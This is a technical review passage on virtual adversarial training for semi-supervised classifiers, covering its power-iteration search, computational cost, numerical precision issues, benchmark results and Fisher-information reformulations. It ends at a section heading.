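Step 4 of the algorithm printed in the 2017 paper omits ε and sets r to the rescaled gradient itself, although the corresponding equation in the text includes ε. This is evidently a slip. The algorithm in *Distributional Smoothing by Virtual Adversarial Examples* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015), an early version of the 2015 paper, returns εd. Following the 2017 algorithm literally gives a perturbation of length 1 regardless of ε. For the supervised MNIST network, whose best ε was 2, the penalty would be about a quarter of its intended strength if the quadratic approximation held.

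The sign of r depends on the random start, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) compares both signs and keeps the one with the larger divergence. The VAT library Shadow offers a similar correction that takes a little extra computation.

### Counting the passes

The search takes K passes, and the weight gradient of the penalty and the labelled loss take one each, for a total of K + 2. With K = 1 the total is three, which is why Miyato and colleagues say VAT needs no more than three times the computation of ordinary training.

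Miyato and colleagues also give other figures for the same algorithm, which differ because they count different parts of it. The 2017 abstract gives "no more than two pairs" of forward and backward runs for the gradient of the virtual adversarial loss, which excludes the labelled loss. The 2015 abstract gives three pairs for the same gradient. The later abstract leaves out the forward run in step 1, which has no matching backward run. The penalty takes three forward runs and two backward runs in total, so three pairs is a safe upper limit. Their conference poster counts "just two additional back-propagations", one for the power iteration and one for the penalty.

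In fully supervised training, the labelled loss and the penalty can use the same batch, so the forward run for the labelled loss also supplies p(x). The count of three passes is then close but slightly high, because the search needs the gradient with respect to the input but not the weights. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), a study of adversarial training on biomedical text, uses the common estimate that a backward run takes as much computation as two forward runs. About half of that computation goes into the gradient for the weights, which a careful implementation can skip during the search. By this estimate, if a forward run is one unit, ordinary training takes 3 units per example and VAT with this saving takes 8, or about 2.7 times as much.

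In semi-supervised training, however, the penalty batch is usually much larger than the labelled one. At each update, Miyato and colleagues used 64 labelled images and 256 images for the penalty on MNIST, and 32 and 128 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Kreyssig and Woodland also made the penalty batch four times as large as the labelled one. The last three columns of the table give the number of passes per update, counting one pass for each example and leaving out the forward run in step 1.

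| Experiment | Labelled batch | Penalty batch | Labelled loss only | With a random direction (K = 0) | With VAT (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2015 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 350 | 600 |
| MNIST, 2017 | 64 | 256 | 64 | 320 | 576 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10, 2017 | 32 | 128 | 32 | 160 | 288 |
| Speech, 2020 | 200 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

With the 2017 settings, an update takes nine times as many passes as one that uses only the labelled batch, or a little over ten times as many if the forward run in step 1 is included. The total computation also depends on the length of training. On CIFAR-10, the networks had not converged after 48,000 updates, so Miyato and colleagues trained them for 200,000, about 512 times through the 50,000 training images.

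Most of the ninefold increase comes from using unlabelled data, and any method that trains on the same images needs much of the same extra computation. Random perturbation training (RPT) is a fairer comparison for the search itself, because it skips step 3 and uses the random direction directly. On the same batches, VAT takes 576 passes, 1.8 times RPT's 320. That is a significant amount of extra computation for a large network, and each further power iteration would add another 256 passes.

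The search takes far less computation than the direct route because it replaces thousands of backward runs per image with one pass. Adding classes adds no work beyond a slightly larger output layer, and a larger image slows the search only as much as it slows any pass. VAT is slow compared with ordinary training but fast for a method that uses information from the Hessian.

### Running time and memory

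The 2017 paper gives no running times, but measurements of adversarial training with labels show how far running time can differ from what pass counts suggest. *Ignition Phase* (2025) timed a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090D. With standard training, one epoch (one run through the training data) took about 19.25 seconds. An epoch took about 123.85 seconds with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back within its size limit after each one.

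If every pass took equally long, an epoch with 20 passes for the search and one for the weight update would take 21 times as long as a standard epoch. The measured ratio is 6.4, because each search step added only about 5.2 seconds, or 27% of a standard epoch. The difference is probably partly because the search doesn't repeat work such as loading images and updating weights, and partly because it skips the weight gradients.

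If VAT behaved the same way on that machine, its single search step would add about 5 seconds, and computing the penalty's weight gradient would add at most 19 seconds. Supervised training would then take about 2.3 times as long as usual. This is a rough extrapolation from a different method, but it suggests that VAT makes supervised training take at most three times as long, at least when data loading takes a noticeable share of the time.

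Pass counts also leave out memory. *SORA* (2026) compares fast adversarial training methods by their forward and backward passes, but measures time and memory separately because the counts don't account for batch size or the records a framework keeps for backpropagation. One of the methods, ATAS, needed too much memory to run on Tiny ImageNet with an RTX 4090.

VAT's memory use does not grow with the number of search steps, K, because VAT can discard the intermediate values from each step before starting the next. Between steps, it keeps only one input-sized vector and one list of probabilities for each example. The large penalty batch needs more memory because backpropagation has to store the intermediate values of all 256 images at once, but RPT has the same requirement.

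### Exact products by double backpropagation

Finite differences only approximate Hd. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to compute such products exactly without building the matrix. Pearlmutter worked with a network's weights, but the method applies equally to its inputs. As the step size goes to zero, the difference between two gradients, divided by the step size, becomes the derivative of the gradient along d. Differentiating each line of the gradient computation therefore gives a second computation, of about the same size, whose result is Hd. Pearlmutter listed power iteration among the method's uses.

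Current software can do this automatically with double backpropagation, which relies on the identity

Hd = ∇(∇D(r)·d) at r = 0.

The first backward pass computes ∇D while the framework records every operation. The program then takes the dot product of ∇D and the fixed vector d, and a second backward pass differentiates the result through the recorded operations. The gradient is zero at r = 0, but its derivatives are not, so the second pass gives the exact Hessian-vector product without using ξ.

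*Why HVP, not full H*, from the documentation of a Hessian library, estimates that a Hessian-vector product takes roughly one extra backward pass. Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) measured longer times in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, published on ICLR Blogposts. They timed products with the weight Hessian for an image network and two transformers on an NVIDIA A100, and found that a product takes two to four times as long as a gradient and needs two to three times the memory.

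The computation time depended heavily on the software. In compiled JAX code, Hessian-vector products took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, they took four to five times as long for the two transformers, and Dagréou and colleagues had to remove batch normalisation from the image network because it slowed the computation and exhausted the memory. They also tested two alternatives that replace one of the backward runs with derivatives carried forward through the network. In theory these need less memory than double backpropagation, but the advantage disappeared in compiled JAX code, and one of them lost most of it in PyTorch.

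If products with the input Hessian take similar multiples, exact power iteration with K = 1 would raise the total for VAT from three passes to between four and six. The benefit would be small, because the error that an exact Hd removes is smaller than the two that would remain. One multiplication from a random start gives only an approximate eigenvector, and the perturbation that VAT applies is usually long enough to make the quadratic approximation rough. Miyato and colleagues knew of Pearlmutter's method in 2015 but decided against it because some of the standard frameworks of the time made it awkward to implement.

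### Krylov-subspace methods

Power iteration keeps only its latest vector. The vectors d, Hd, H²d and so on span a Krylov subspace, and a method that searches this whole subspace can find a better approximation to the eigenvector with the same products. The Lanczos algorithm is the standard choice for this. In the example with 4 and 1 on the diagonal, two products give power iteration a curvature of 3.95, while Lanczos finds the exact maximum of 4. But Lanczos has nothing to combine until the second product, so it offers no advantage at K = 1.

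Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Training*, also use a Krylov subspace, but to attack a classifier. Their loss uses the true label, so its gradient g at x is not zero. They approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the perturbation and set its derivative to zero, which gives the direction H⁻¹g, up to sign. Since inverting H would take far too long, they find the combination of g, Hg, H²g and further products that comes closest to solving the equation. They compute the products by finite differences, as VAT does, so each dimension of the subspace takes one pass.

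The number of dimensions depends on the accuracy required. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, at the looser end of the range they recommend, their method used 43 dimensions for MNIST, 65 for CIFAR-10 and 746 for ImageNet photographs. They point out that it needs fewer than four rounds, compared with 7 or 20 for PGD. But each round of PGD takes only one pass, while three rounds of their method with 65 dimensions take about 195 passes. They report that generating examples for the whole of CIFAR-10 took an hour longer than with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of four attacks.

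Training on these examples made the networks more robust in their tests. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with their method classified 45.98% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 40.59% after training with PGD. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 85.47% against 80.64%.

The method cannot directly replace VAT's search. When the target is the network's own output, the gradient g is zero, so every vector in the subspace is also zero. The Hessian H has no inverse, since most of its eigenvalues are zero. Even where an inverse exists, multiplying g by it divides each component by the corresponding eigenvalue, which favours directions of low curvature over the dominant one.

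### Choosing ξ, and the problem of low precision

Pearlmutter describes two opposing errors in finite differences. If ξ is too large, the gradient no longer changes in proportion to the step, so the approximation to Hd is poor. If ξ is too small, rounding destroys the result, first when the computer adds a tiny step to a much larger number and again when it subtracts two nearly identical gradients. VAT doesn't subtract gradients, but it performs an equivalent subtraction in the network's output layer, where the gradient depends on the difference between the displaced and clean probabilities.

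Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ in all their 2017 experiments, and the PyTorch library pytorch_adapt uses it as the default. This value is very small for single precision, the usual 32-bit format, in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With 3,072 inputs, a typical entry of ξd is 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, so adding ξd would leave about nine in ten pixels in that range unchanged.

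Losing these entries does little harm when K = 1, because the starting direction is random anyway and the few remaining entries form another random direction. Rounding in the output is a bigger concern. In the logistic example, a step of 10⁻⁶ along the first input raises the probability of 0.9 by 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is between four and five times the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers near 0.9. With two classes, any non-zero difference still gives the right direction, but with ten, the direction depends on the relative sizes of ten differences, which rounding can distort.

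Many networks now train partly in 16-bit formats, which save time and memory. Numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart in float16 and about 0.004 apart in bfloat16, so a step of 10⁻⁶ does not change pixels in that range. If no pixel in the image changes, the two outputs are identical, the gradient is zero, and rescaling it means dividing zero by zero. Programs often prevent this error by adding a tiny constant to the gradient's length, but r is then zero, and training continues without the penalty or any warning. The Shadow library has an optional check that warns about small perturbations.

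A common rule of thumb is to balance the two errors by setting ξ near the square root of the spacing. For outputs and slopes of ordinary size, this gives about 0.0002 in single precision, 0.02 in float16 and 0.06 in bfloat16. Kreyssig and Woodland chose 0.005 because they wanted ξ as small as possible without numerical trouble. Qian and colleagues got their best results with a step factor below 10⁻⁵, but that value is not comparable because they multiply it by the gradient itself instead of a vector of length 1.

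Some implementations use a much larger ξ, and at least one in PyTorch defaults to ξ = 10 with ε = 1. The gradient is then computed at a point ten times as far from x as the final perturbation, and may not approximate Hd. With ξ close to ε, the search is more like the one-step attack from a random starting point that Wong and Rice studied, with the network's output in place of the label. The search may still find a useful direction, but the eigenvector argument no longer applies.

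A safer option is to keep ξ small and run the search in single precision, even if the rest of training uses 16 bits. The clean outputs in step 1 then also need single precision, or the rounding difference between the two runs would be far larger than the effect of ξd. Dropout must also switch off the same units in the clean and displaced runs. Otherwise the outputs differ even at r = 0, ∇D(0) is no longer zero, and with ξ = 10⁻⁶ this leftover gradient overwhelms the term that contains H.

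## What the experiments of 2015 to 2019 showed

VAT's search is worth its extra passes only if smoothing a network in its worst direction works better than smoothing it in random ones. Miyato and colleagues tested this in 2017 by training the same networks with VAT and with RPT, which skips the search and uses random directions. They used all the training labels in two of the six comparisons, but in the rest they kept only a few labels and treated the remaining images as unlabelled.

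They tuned ε separately for each method, so RPT could use longer perturbations. On fully labelled MNIST they tried values up to 50 for RPT and up to 5 for VAT. They trained each of those MNIST networks ten times from different starting weights and repeated the other experiments three times. The table gives the average percentage of test images that the networks misclassified.

| Dataset | Labelled images | RPT | VAT | Share of RPT's errors removed |
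|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30 | 5.81 | 8% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58 | 1.27 | 20% |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81 | 1.36 | 80% |
| SVHN, small network | 1,000 | 8.41 | 6.83 | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 4,000 | 18.56 | 14.87 | 20% |

VAT had the lower error in every comparison, usually by about a fifth. The semi-supervised results on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are the most convincing, because the gaps of 1.58 and 3.69 points are many times the variation between runs (a standard deviation of at most 0.29). The MNIST result with 1,000 labels is much weaker evidence, because RPT's standard deviation was 0.54 and three runs are too few to rule out chance. With 100 labels the gap is very large, but not typical of the other five comparisons.

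When every training image is labelled, using virtual labels instead of the true ones makes little difference. On MNIST, a network trained without an adversarial penalty had an error of 1.11%. Ordinary adversarial training with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation reduced this to 0.71%, and VAT reduced it to 0.64%. Most of the gain seems to come from perturbing the images in a direction that sharply increases the loss, whether that loss is measured against the true label or the virtual one.

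VAT was not the best method on every benchmark. Ladder networks, which also train the network to reconstruct its own noisy hidden values, had lower error rates on MNIST, with 0.57% using all labels and 1.06% using 100. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, VAT on a larger network reached 14.18%, while the best earlier result was 16.55%, from the Π model. The Π model penalises changes in the output under random perturbations. It was slightly ahead on SVHN, with 5.43% against VAT's 5.77%.

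The error rates with few labels are also somewhat optimistic. For MNIST with 100 labels, Miyato and colleagues chose ε using a validation set of 1,000 labelled images, ten times the number of labelled images they trained on. Someone with only 100 labels could not do this, and the choice of ε matters. In their 2015 experiments, they searched for ε between 0.2 and 0.4 with 100 labels, but between 1.5 and 2.5 with 600 or more. The comparison with RPT is still fair, since both methods had the same advantage.

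*Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (2017) compares VAT and RPT when training uses no labels. The network sorts inputs into clusters, and the objective rewards confident assignments and clusters of similar size. Accuracy is the share of inputs in the right class under the best matching of clusters to classes. VAT reached 98.4% on MNIST and 57.3% on SVHN, while RPT reached 89.6% and 35.9% even though its perturbations were ten times as long. But the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-10 (45.6% and 45.5%), and RPT was slightly ahead on Reuters news articles (71.9% against 71.0%), a difference well within the variation between runs.

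### Why the worst direction works better

Miyato and colleagues explained VAT's advantage over RPT by arguing that random directions make the training gradient noisier and that penalising the largest eigenvalue is a better objective than penalising the sum of all the eigenvalues.

To separate the two, they measured the noise as the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient divided by the length of its average. On fully labelled MNIST, RPT's noise was up to three times VAT's. They then averaged RPT's gradient over nine random directions for each update, which reduces the noise from the choice of direction by a factor of three. They also raised RPT's weight α to 7, the best value they found for it, and left VAT's at 1. Both methods used ε = 2.

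At the start of training, the averaged RPT gradient was no noisier than VAT's, yet RPT still had the higher error and left the network more sensitive to virtual adversarial perturbations. Lower gradient noise therefore can't fully explain VAT's advantage, and the choice of objective must account for some of it. Averaging also takes more computation, since nine random directions need nine passes for the penalty, compared with two for VAT.

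This was one experiment on one dataset. Keeping ε at 2 may have put RPT at a disadvantage, since random perturbations generally need to be longer, and raising α compensates for this only while the quadratic approximation holds. Under that approximation, a ten-class network with 784 inputs has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so a random direction gives on average at most 9/784 of the worst-case penalty. With a weight of 7, that is at most about 8% of VAT's penalty on the same network. A heavier weight would have brought the two penalties closer, but apparently it did not improve accuracy. That fits the second explanation, because a heavy random penalty also suppresses sensitivity that the classifier needs.

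### Adding entropy minimisation

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues added a second penalty, which discourages the network from being smooth merely by staying undecided. It is the entropy of the network's output:

−Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability evenly across classes and zero when it gives one class all of it. For two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. Minimising entropy makes the network put most of its probability on one class for each unlabelled image. This adds little computation, because VAT already runs the network on the clean images and training only has to carry the derivatives of the entropy back through that run.

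The next table gives test errors for the larger network with and without augmentation. The augmentation consisted of small random shifts of the training images and, on CIFAR-10, horizontal flips.

| Training | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 5.77 | 14.18 |
| VAT and entropy minimisation | 4.28 | 13.15 |
| VAT with augmentation | 5.42 | 11.36 |
| VAT and entropy minimisation with augmentation | 3.86 | 10.55 |

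Adding entropy minimisation to VAT removed about a quarter of the errors on SVHN and 7% of those on CIFAR-10, and the reductions were similar with data augmentation. The combination had the lowest error of the methods Miyato and colleagues listed for each dataset. They did not test entropy minimisation without VAT, so their figures don't show how much it could achieve by itself.

There is good reason to expect the two penalties to need each other, because a network can reduce its entropy without moving the boundary. In a logistic classifier, multiplying the weights by ten makes nearly every output confident, even for points close to the boundary. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018), following earlier work by Grandvalet and Bengio, argues that unless something limits how abruptly the output can change, a boundary may lie right beside the training points even when their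 entropy is low. VAT penalises this because a perturbation of length ε would carry those points across the boundary.

The same paper includes a partial test. Its networks learn from labelled images of one kind, such as house numbers, and must classify unlabelled images of another, such as handwritten digits. The baseline method makes the network's internal features hard to tell apart between the two kinds. Adding entropy minimisation raised accuracy in six of seven tasks, and adding VAT as well raised it further in six of seven. From house numbers to handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 83.1% with entropy minimisation, then to 94.5% with VAT. VAT reduced accuracy only from CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another set of photographs, from 79.1% to 78.3%. STL-10 has a very small training set, which the paper says makes entropy estimates unreliable.

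Miyato and colleagues also concluded from their results that the effects of VAT and augmentation overlap little. Testing this properly would require a run with augmentation and no VAT, which their semi-supervised tables lack. The clustering experiments include such a run for Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. Accuracy was 24.0% with VAT alone, 45.1% with a penalty on changes under rotation, scaling and similar distortions, and 70.0% with both. The two methods complement each other here, but the dataset favours the distortion penalty because the researchers built it by making 20 distorted copies of each character.

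### How many iterations, and how large a perturbation

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues also varied K, the number of power iterations. Test error was 14.18% with K = 1, 14.19% with K = 2 and 14.25% with K = 4. The penalty rose sharply between K = 0 and K = 1 and then levelled off. With their batch sizes, going from one iteration to four raises the number of passes per update from 288 to 672 without lowering the test error.

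They inferred that λ1 must be much larger than λ2 in these networks, since power iteration converges quickly when it is, but warned that this might not hold elsewhere. The penalty levelled off, which supports their inference. The unchanged test error is weaker evidence, because one iteration might also be enough for training if λ1 and λ2 were nearly equal.

The number of classes also limits what such tests can show. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues were surprised that K made little difference on two artificial datasets, each with 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Both datasets had two classes, for which one iteration gives the exact direction, so K could hardly have mattered. A dataset with hundreds of classes would be a harder test, because many more eigenvalues could be close to λ1.

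The results for ε fit the theory less well. The derivation of the eigenvector assumes a small perturbation, but the value of ε that worked best on CIFAR-10 produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption". Smaller values produced images that people could hardly distinguish from the clean ones, but the networks were less accurate. Accuracy was also lower at larger values, because training smoothed the output over images unlike any in the dataset.

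The commands published with the *vat tf* code set ε to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for SVHN without augmentation, and to 8 and 3.5 with augmentation. The values for the two datasets are not directly comparable because the CIFAR-10 images are first whitened, which removes correlations between pixels and evens out their variation. An ε of 10 is ten million times the step of 10⁻⁶ at which the search takes its gradient.

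VAT in its best setting therefore finds a direction that is steep very close to the image and then follows it a long way. At that distance, the penalty need not be close to ½ε²λ1, and some other direction may change the output more. The formula explains why a gradient taken near x is informative, but not why such a long step gives the best accuracy, which is known only from experiments. The researchers measured the penalty at the full length, so the claim that the search finds a much more damaging direction than a random draw doesn't depend on the approximation.

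VAT can also be quite sensitive to ε, and a poor choice can remove most of its benefit. In *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) tested an extended version of VAT on MNIST with 100 labels. Accuracy was 98.89% with ε = 1.5 and 95.65% with ε = 4, so the error was about four times as high with the larger value.

### Perturbing words instead of pixels

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) instead perturbed word embeddings, the lists of 256 or 512 numbers by which their network represents each word. They perturbed all the embeddings in a text together, using one power iteration to find the direction. Because a perturbed embedding usually matches no real word, they proposed the method only to improve accuracy,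 not as a defence against attackers.

Unlike pixels, embeddings are learned, so training could make them all very large. A perturbation of fixed length would then be negligible, and the penalty would shrink without the network becoming any smoother. To prevent this, the researchers rescaled the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one across the vocabulary, weighting each word by its frequency.

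The main test was IMDB, a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, with 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones and 25,000 for testing. The network first learned to predict the next word in these texts, which already gave a strong classifier with an error of 7.39%. Random perturbations of labelled and unlabelled reviews reduced the error to 6.78%, adversarial training on the labelled reviews to 6.21%, and VAT to 5.91%. With VAT, the network misclassified about 220 fewer test reviews than with random perturbations.

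Compared with the same starting point, VAT also reduced the error on product reviews from 6.24% to 5.54% and on news articles in 55 categories from 7.40% to 7.05%. On DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia pages in 14 categories where every training text has a label, it reduced the error from 0.90% to 0.76%, while random perturbations reduced it to 0.85%. These gains are smaller than the best ones on images, probably in part because the networks had already learned a lot from predicting words.

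In the embeddings learned without VAT, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", since the two words appear in similar sentences. Training with VAT moved it to 21st place. When the two words lie close together, a small perturbation can turn a positive review into a negative one, so the VAT penalty tends to push them apart.

On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, VAT raised the classifier's error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while adversarial training on the labelled excerpts alone gave an error of 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had overwhelmed the loss on the 9,596 labelled excerpts, which average only 20 words. Each update used 64 labelled texts for the loss and 512 texts for the penalty.

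The source of the unlabelled texts may also have mattered. They were nearly eight million Amazon reviews, written by different people for a different purpose, so smoothing the classifier around them may do little to place the boundary correctly between positive and negative excerpts from film critics. Using adversarial training and VAT together gave the lowest error, 16.6%, but this is only about two excerpts better than adversarial training alone in a test set of 1,066, so it is weak evidence that the unlabelled reviews helped.

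### The cluster assumption and the sign of the perturbation

The benchmarks show that VAT often works with few labels. Kim and colleagues tried to explain why by proving a result about an idealised version of it. They consider the inputs whose most likely class has a true probability at least some margin above that of every other class. Under the cluster assumption, these inputs form separate clusters, and only a small share δ of inputs lies outside them. The idealised version allows only classifiers that keep the same predicted class within a distance ε of every input in the clusters. From these, it selects the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n labelled examples.

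If δ and ε are small enough, this classifier agrees with the best possible one on at least a share 1 − δ of all inputs. The probability that this fails shrinks exponentially as n grows. The proof has three steps:

1. A classifier that never changes its prediction within ε of these inputs can't have a boundary running through a cluster, so it gives each cluster a single class.
2. Choosing the classes then amounts to a vote among the labelled points in each cluster. The correct class is sure to win if its lead there exceeds the number of labelled points outside all clusters.
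3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value, makes a wrong outcome exponentially unlikely as labels are added.

The MNIST results are consistent with this. Going from 100 labels to 1,000 reduced VAT's error only from 1.36% to 1.27%, as one would expect if 100 labels were enough to identify the class of nearly every cluster. With 20 labels, Kim and colleagues measured only 67.04% accuracy for VAT, which suggests that VAT assigned some clusters the wrong class.

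The theorem supports VAT's aim more than its algorithm. It assumes that the prediction stays the same under every small perturbation of every input in the clusters, whereas VAT tests one perturbation of each training input and measures a divergence instead of a change of class. Kim and colleagues present VAT as a practical approximation and don't prove that the guarantee applies to it.

They also changed how VAT chooses the sign of its perturbation, keeping whichever of r and −r gives the larger divergence. This takes one extra forward run. The quadratic approximation can't tell the two apart, but in a two-class logistic classifier the next term of the expansion can. For an input with p above 0.5, the divergence towards the boundary exceeds the divergence away from it by approximately

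⅓ p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ε³‖w‖³.

In the earlier example, with p = 0.9, ‖w‖ = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.0030, which matches the difference between the exact divergences of 0.0129 towards the boundary and 0.0099 away from it.

The correction hardly matters for such a small ε, but the relative difference grows with ε, and the values of ε that work best in practice are large. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that in a deep network the perturbation with the larger divergence may point away from the boundary if the output fluctuates near the input. They expect VAT's own smoothing to make this less common.

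Their complete method, FAT, also uses the perturbation to create artificial training points. It moves each input a fixed distance in the chosen direction, keeps the result if the network's prediction for it is uncertain, and trains the network to classify it as belonging to none of the real classes. These points lie near the current boundary and help move it into the gaps between clusters. They are misleading while the classifier is poor, so their weight starts at zero and rises during training.

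On MNIST with 100 labels, FAT reached similar accuracy to VAT in about a seventh of the epochs. Each FAT epoch took 2.09 times as long as a supervised epoch, compared with 1.37 times for VAT, so FAT was roughly four to five times faster overall. VAT's ratio is lower than its number of passes would suggest, perhaps because the supervised and semi-supervised epochs did different amounts of work.

FAT reached higher final accuracy than VAT on SVHN with 1,000 labels (95.94% against 93.17%) and on MNIST with 20 labels (96.32% against 67.04%), but the two were almost equal on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels (85.31% against 85.13%). Kim and colleagues never tested the choice of sign without the artificial points, so those points may account for most or even all of the faster training and higher accuracy.

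## The Fisher information matrix gives the same direction from first derivatives

VAT's derivation defines H through second derivatives, but first derivatives are enough to compute it because H is a Fisher information matrix, as Abbas and colleagues noted in 2016. This identity leads to two exact methods that also avoid the small step ξ.

### Why the second derivatives cancel

Only the logarithms of the perturbed probabilities depend on r, because the clean output is constant. The Hessian of the divergence at r = 0 is therefore

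H = −Σ pₖ ∇² ln pₖ.

The first derivative of ln pₖ is ∇pₖ/pₖ. Differentiating once more gives

∇² ln pₖ = ∇²pₖ/pₖ − (∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ.

The last term is an outer product, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the slope for input i times the slope for input j. Multiplying the equation by pₖ and adding up the classes turns the middle term into Σ ∇²pₖ, which is the second derivative of Σ pₖ. The probabilities always add up to 1, so this sum is zero. What remains is

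H = Σ pₖ (∇ln pₖ)(∇ln pₖ)ᵀ.

The right-hand side is the Fisher information matrix, F, which statisticians usually use to measure how much information an observation provides about a model's parameters. Here the input x takes the place of the parameters, and the class is the observation.

The identity holds in the logistic example with w = (3, 4) and p = 0.9. The two log-probabilities have gradients 0.1w and −0.9w, so F = (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81) wwᵀ = 0.09 wwᵀ, the same matrix as before.

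The cancellation depends on the virtual label. With a true label y, the weighted sum contains the single term ∇²p_y/p_y, which nothing cancels. The Hessian that Qian and colleagues use for their attack therefore contains second derivatives of p_y, unlike VAT's.

The proof also assumes that the outputs have second derivatives, but a piecewise-linear network has none where two linear pieces meet. Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, recall that these points lie in a finite number of hyperplanes, so an input almost never falls exactly on one. A more practical limit is that F describes only the linear piece around x, and a VAT perturbation of the usual length may cross many pieces.

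### At most C − 1 sensitive directions

Multiplying any vector by F gives a weighted sum of the C gradients ∇ln pₖ. Because Σ pₖ ∇ln pₖ = 0, any one of these gradients can be computed from the others, so F has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) proves this bound and points out that it is small compared with the size of the matrix. For ImageNet photographs with 150,528 input values and 1,000 classes, at most 999 of the 150,528 eigenvalues are non-zero.

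For a CIFAR-10 image, at least 3,063 of the matrix's 3,072 eigenvalues are zero. Small steps along the corresponding eigenvectors leave the output unchanged to second order, so VAT's penalty hardly acts on them. Grementieri and Fioresi moved MNIST digits a long way in such directions. The images soon looked like meaningless noise to a person, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

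With two classes, both gradients lie on the same line, which is why one power iteration is exact apart from the sign.

A two-class network needs no search. A single backward run from ln p₁ at the clean input gives the dominant eigenvector after rescaling. That gradient is usually not zero, because the class gradients cancel only when averaged. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, this method would save the forward run at the displaced input.

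### Exact products with the Jacobian

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits s₁, …, s_C into probabilities with the softmax function, pₖ = exp(sₖ)/Σ exp(sⱼ). The gradient of ln pₖ is then the gradient of sₖ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, use this to write

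F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian of the logits, with one row for each class, and diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A program can multiply F by a vector d without building either F or J:

1. Compute u = Jd, the rate at which each logit changes along d. Forward-mode differentiation does this by carrying the slope along d through the layers together with the ordinary values.
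2. Compute vₖ = pₖ(uₖ − ū), where ū is the probability-weighted average of u. These are the rates at which the probabilities change.
3. Compute Jᵀv with one ordinary backward run that starts from v at the logits.

Suppose a network with two inputs and three classes gives p = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and its logits have gradients (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The average logit gradient is (1, 0.25), so the gradients of the log-probabilities are (1, −0.25), (−1, 0.75) and (−1, −0.25). Adding up their outer products, weighted by the probabilities, gives

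F = [[1, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.1875]].

The matrix F has eigenvalues 1.071 and 0.117, and its dominant eigenvector is (0.962, −0.272). For d = (0.6, 0.8), the three steps give u = (1.2, 0.8, 0), then v = (0.2, 0, −0.2), then Fd = (0.4, 0). Rescaling gives (1, 0), which raises the curvature from 0.24 to 1, or 93% of the maximum. A second multiplication raises it to 1.070.

VAT's finite-difference search is almost the same, but its backward run starts from q − p, the difference between the displaced and clean probabilities. In the example, with ξ = 0.01, (q − p)/ξ is (0.1998, −0.0003, −0.1995), very close to the exact v.

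The exact product improves little on finite differences in ordinary conditions, but it avoids their problems with rounding and dropout. Rounding is not a problem because the exact product adds no step to the pixels, and dropout is not a problem because every derivative comes from the same run of the network. Unlike double backpropagation, it never differentiates a backward pass.

### Solving a C by C problem instead

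The other exact method finds the dominant eigenvector directly. Let A be the table with I rows and C columns whose columns are √pₖ ∇ln pₖ. Then F = AAᵀ. Reversing the order gives a much smaller matrix, M = AᵀA, which has only C rows and C columns. Its entries are

Mᵢⱼ = √(pᵢpⱼ) (∇ln pᵢ · ∇ln pⱼ).

If z is an eigenvector of M with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, then

F(Az) = A(AᵀAz) = λAz,

so Az is an eigenvector of F with the same eigenvalue. The program computes the class gradients, finds the dominant eigenvector of M, multiplies it by A and rescales the result.

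In the three-class example, M has rows (0.531, −0.420, −0.331), (−0.420, 0.391, 0.203) and (−0.331, 0.203, 0.266). Its eigenvalues are 1.071, 0.117 and 0. The dominant eigenvector is z = (0.704, −0.564, −0.432), which gives Az = (0.996, −0.282). Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.962, −0.272) again. M is larger than F here only because the example has two inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, M is 10 by 10 and F is 3,072 by 3,072.

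### How the costs grow with the number of classes

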